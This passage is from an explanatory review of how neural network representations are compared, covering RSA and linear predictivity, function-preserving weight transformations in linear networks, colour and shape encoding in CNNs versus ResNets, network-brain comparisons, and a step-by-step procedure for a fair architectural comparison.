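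| XOR from "at least one" and "not both" | 1.41 | 0 |
| Copies $X$ and $Y$ | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The two XOR networks have a correlation of −0.79 with each other, and each has a correlation of −0.32 with the network that copies. These values are extreme because there are only four inputs, but their order is the same as in the trained networks. Networks that compute an easy feature tend to agree because there is essentially one way to represent it, up to a linear transformation.

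### Function and representation in linear networks

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out exactly how far function and representation can come apart in a two-layer linear network. Such a network computes

$$h = W_1 x, \qquad \hat{y} = W_2 h$$

For any invertible matrix $Q$, one can replace $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$. The output stays the same for every input, because $Q^{-1}Q$ cancels, but the hidden activations change from $h$ to $Qh$. If the columns of $H$ are the activations for each input, the matrix of similarities between inputs changes from $H^\top H$ to

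$$H^\top Q^\top Q H$$

The two are equal if $Q$ is a rotation or reflection, but generally not otherwise. The hidden activations can also carry information about the inputs that the output layer ignores, so they can vary even more without changing the output. Braun and colleagues arranged the hidden activations for a set of items in the shape of an elephant, and the network still solved its task perfectly.

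If a solution also minimises either the total size of the weights or that of the activations and output weights, the task and the training inputs completely determine its similarity matrix. RSA between networks of the same type then reliably reflects whether they compute the same function. But the two types generally have different matrices, so networks of different types look imperfectly matched even when they compute the same function.

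Linear predictivity, the other common method of comparison, fits a linear regression from one network's activations to another's. Its results also depended more on the type of solution than on the function the networks computed. A network that carried a lot of irrelevant information could predict the activations of a network with a different function quite well, because it had more to predict them from.

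Braun and colleagues then asked what would push a network towards a constrained solution. Accuracy on new data doesn't, and neither does robustness to noise in the inputs, because both depend only on the overall function $W_2W_1$. Robustness to noise in the weights does. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss over $P$ examples is

$$\frac{1}{2P}\left(\lVert W_1 X \rVert^2 + \lVert W_2 \rVert^2 + c\right)$$

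where the columns of $X$ are the inputs and $c$ doesn't depend on the noise. Errors in the output weights do more damage when the activations are large, and errors in the input weights do more damage when the output weights are large. Minimising both terms leaves only one possible similarity matrix.

They found similar freedom in a ReLU network trained on handwritten digits. They changed its hidden activations so that the activations for 1,024 images together formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image. Other changes that preserved the function exactly, such as adding units that don't affect the output, made the network more sensitive to noise in its weights.

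These results show which representations are possible, but not which ones training usually produces. The digit network began with small weights, and its representation reflected its task until the researchers altered it, so ordinary training may avoid the most extreme solutions. But Lampinen and colleagues compared networks trained in the ordinary way, and RSA was still misleading.

### Colour and shape in CNNs and ResNets

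Lampinen and colleagues trained plain convolutional networks (CNNs) and ResNets to report an object's colour, shape and texture, each through a separate output. In the last layer that still preserves position, after pooling, colour explained the most variance in the plain CNNs, while shape explained the most in the ResNets. The difference was weaker in the layer before the output. They trained 32 networks per condition, so random initialisation is unlikely to explain the difference.

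Both kinds of network learned colour fastest and shape slowest, so learning order doesn't explain the difference. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the residual connections might favour features that require combining information from a large area. But they did not find a corresponding shift when they added residual connections to simple networks on binary inputs, so this remains a guess.

The contrast also depended on the task. In a second experiment, each image contained three objects, and the network had to classify the properties of one object and report whether the other two matched in colour, shape or texture. Here both architectures represented colour and texture more strongly than shape, and the differences nearly vanished by the layer before the output. Follow-up experiments suggest that both the extra objects and the switch to features with two values contributed to the change.

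The first experiment does not show that ResNets are "shape-biased" in the sense of Geirhos and colleagues. In their conflict test, the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 mostly classified images by texture, and the ResNet20 that Scimeca and colleagues tested used colour, as their other architectures did. Shape can explain the most variance in a network with a separate output for each feature, while a network of the same family does not use shape when colour is enough for the task. We can therefore infer little from the architecture without knowing the task and the measure.

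### Comparing networks with brains

Neuroscientists use linear predictivity and RSA to judge how well a network models a brain. Farahat's dissertation, *On the predictive and explanative roles of deep neural networks in neuroscience* (2025), distinguishes a network that predicts brain activity accurately from one that helps to explain it. One chapter found that sufficiently complex convolutional networks with random weights predict responses well in early visual cortex but not in late visual cortex. Good prediction in the early areas is therefore no evidence that a network learned anything the brain also learned.

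Quite different trained networks predict brain activity about equally well. In a 2025 perspective paper, Lampinen and colleagues suggest this may be because the networks' representations are all dominated by the simplest or most common features, which almost any training would produce. If such features dominate brain activity too, a network could explain most of the variance and still miss the features that matter for harder computations. Nobody has established that brains have this bias, and brains probably learn by different rules than networks do.

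Researchers often judge a network's score against how well one person's brain activity predicts another's, assuming that no model could be expected to do better. Lampinen and colleagues point out that two brains might compute the same feature in incompatible ways, as the two XOR networks do. Each brain would then predict the other poorly, and a model could do as well without computing the feature at all. This problem appears among their own networks, where those that computed only easy features matched those that computed hard ones better than the hard-feature networks matched each other.

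### Why systems converge anyway

Separately trained networks often have similar representations, and even networks and brains often resemble each other, which is surprising if representations are so free to vary. Lampinen and colleagues consider two explanations. The pessimistic one is that the systems agree mostly on easy features. The optimistic one is that constraints limit which representations a system can learn. Only some solutions may be efficient to compute, and learning may reach only some of those.

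Braun and colleagues' result on noisy weights supports the optimistic explanation, because it identifies a pressure that could act on both brains and networks. Synapses are unreliable, and common training methods favour small weights. Under such a pressure, agreement between two systems would be evidence about what they compute. However, Braun and colleagues caution that the pressure is a bias of particular systems rather than a general principle.

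The two explanations are compatible, but they predict different things about hard features. If shared constraints are strong, networks that compute the same hard feature should resemble each other apart from their easy features. Lampinen and colleagues' small networks mostly didn't, which favours the pessimistic explanation in that case. Larger networks that learn many related tasks may have less freedom to differ, but one can't tell from similarity scores dominated by easy features.

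### A procedure for a fair comparison

A fair comparison of what plain CNNs and ResNets learn about colour and shape would go roughly as follows.

1. **Match the data and the accuracy.** Train both architectures on the same images and labels for the same number of epochs, as Liu and colleagues did with CLIP and DINO. If one ends up more accurate, also compare checkpoints with equal accuracy. Match depth where possible, since deeper networks can rely more on shortcuts.
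2. **Train several networks of each kind.** Five is a reasonable minimum for RSA. The similarity between two ResNets trained on the same task is the natural reference for the similarity between a ResNet and a plain CNN. If the first is 0.41, a score of 0.40 for the second is no sign of a difference.
3. **Measure untrained copies.** In Kutluozen and colleagues' scenes, probes on an untrained DINOv3 recovered people's positions with an $R^2$ of 0.41 and animals' positions with only 0.17. Comparing trained scores alone would give training too much credit for the first.
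4. **Use the same family of probes and the same pooling.** Choose the layer separately for each network, using images that are not in the final test, and report the scores for the other layers too. If the ranking changes with a second family of probes, report both rankings. Probes on random numbers show how much a flexible probe can score by overfitting.
5. **Report variance explained separately from decodability.** Both architectures might encode shape perfectly while it accounts for very different shares of the activations. RSA would then show a difference that need not affect what either network can report.
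6. **Run conflict tests.** Use further copies trained on images in which colour and shape always agree. Only this step directly shows which feature the outputs follow. Repeat it with objects of different sizes and with different numbers of classes, because the contrast that Lampinen and colleagues found did not survive a change of task.
7. **Intervene on the activations.** Swap the encoding of colour between two images, then that of shape, and count how often the output changes as expected. Scale any edits to the natural difference between the feature's values in that network, since the same absolute change may be large in one architecture and negligible in the other.

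Steps 1 to 5 may show that the two architectures have different representations, but the last two steps are needed to show that they use different features. If the conflict tests and interventions give the same results for both architectures, they may just be computing the same thing in different ways.
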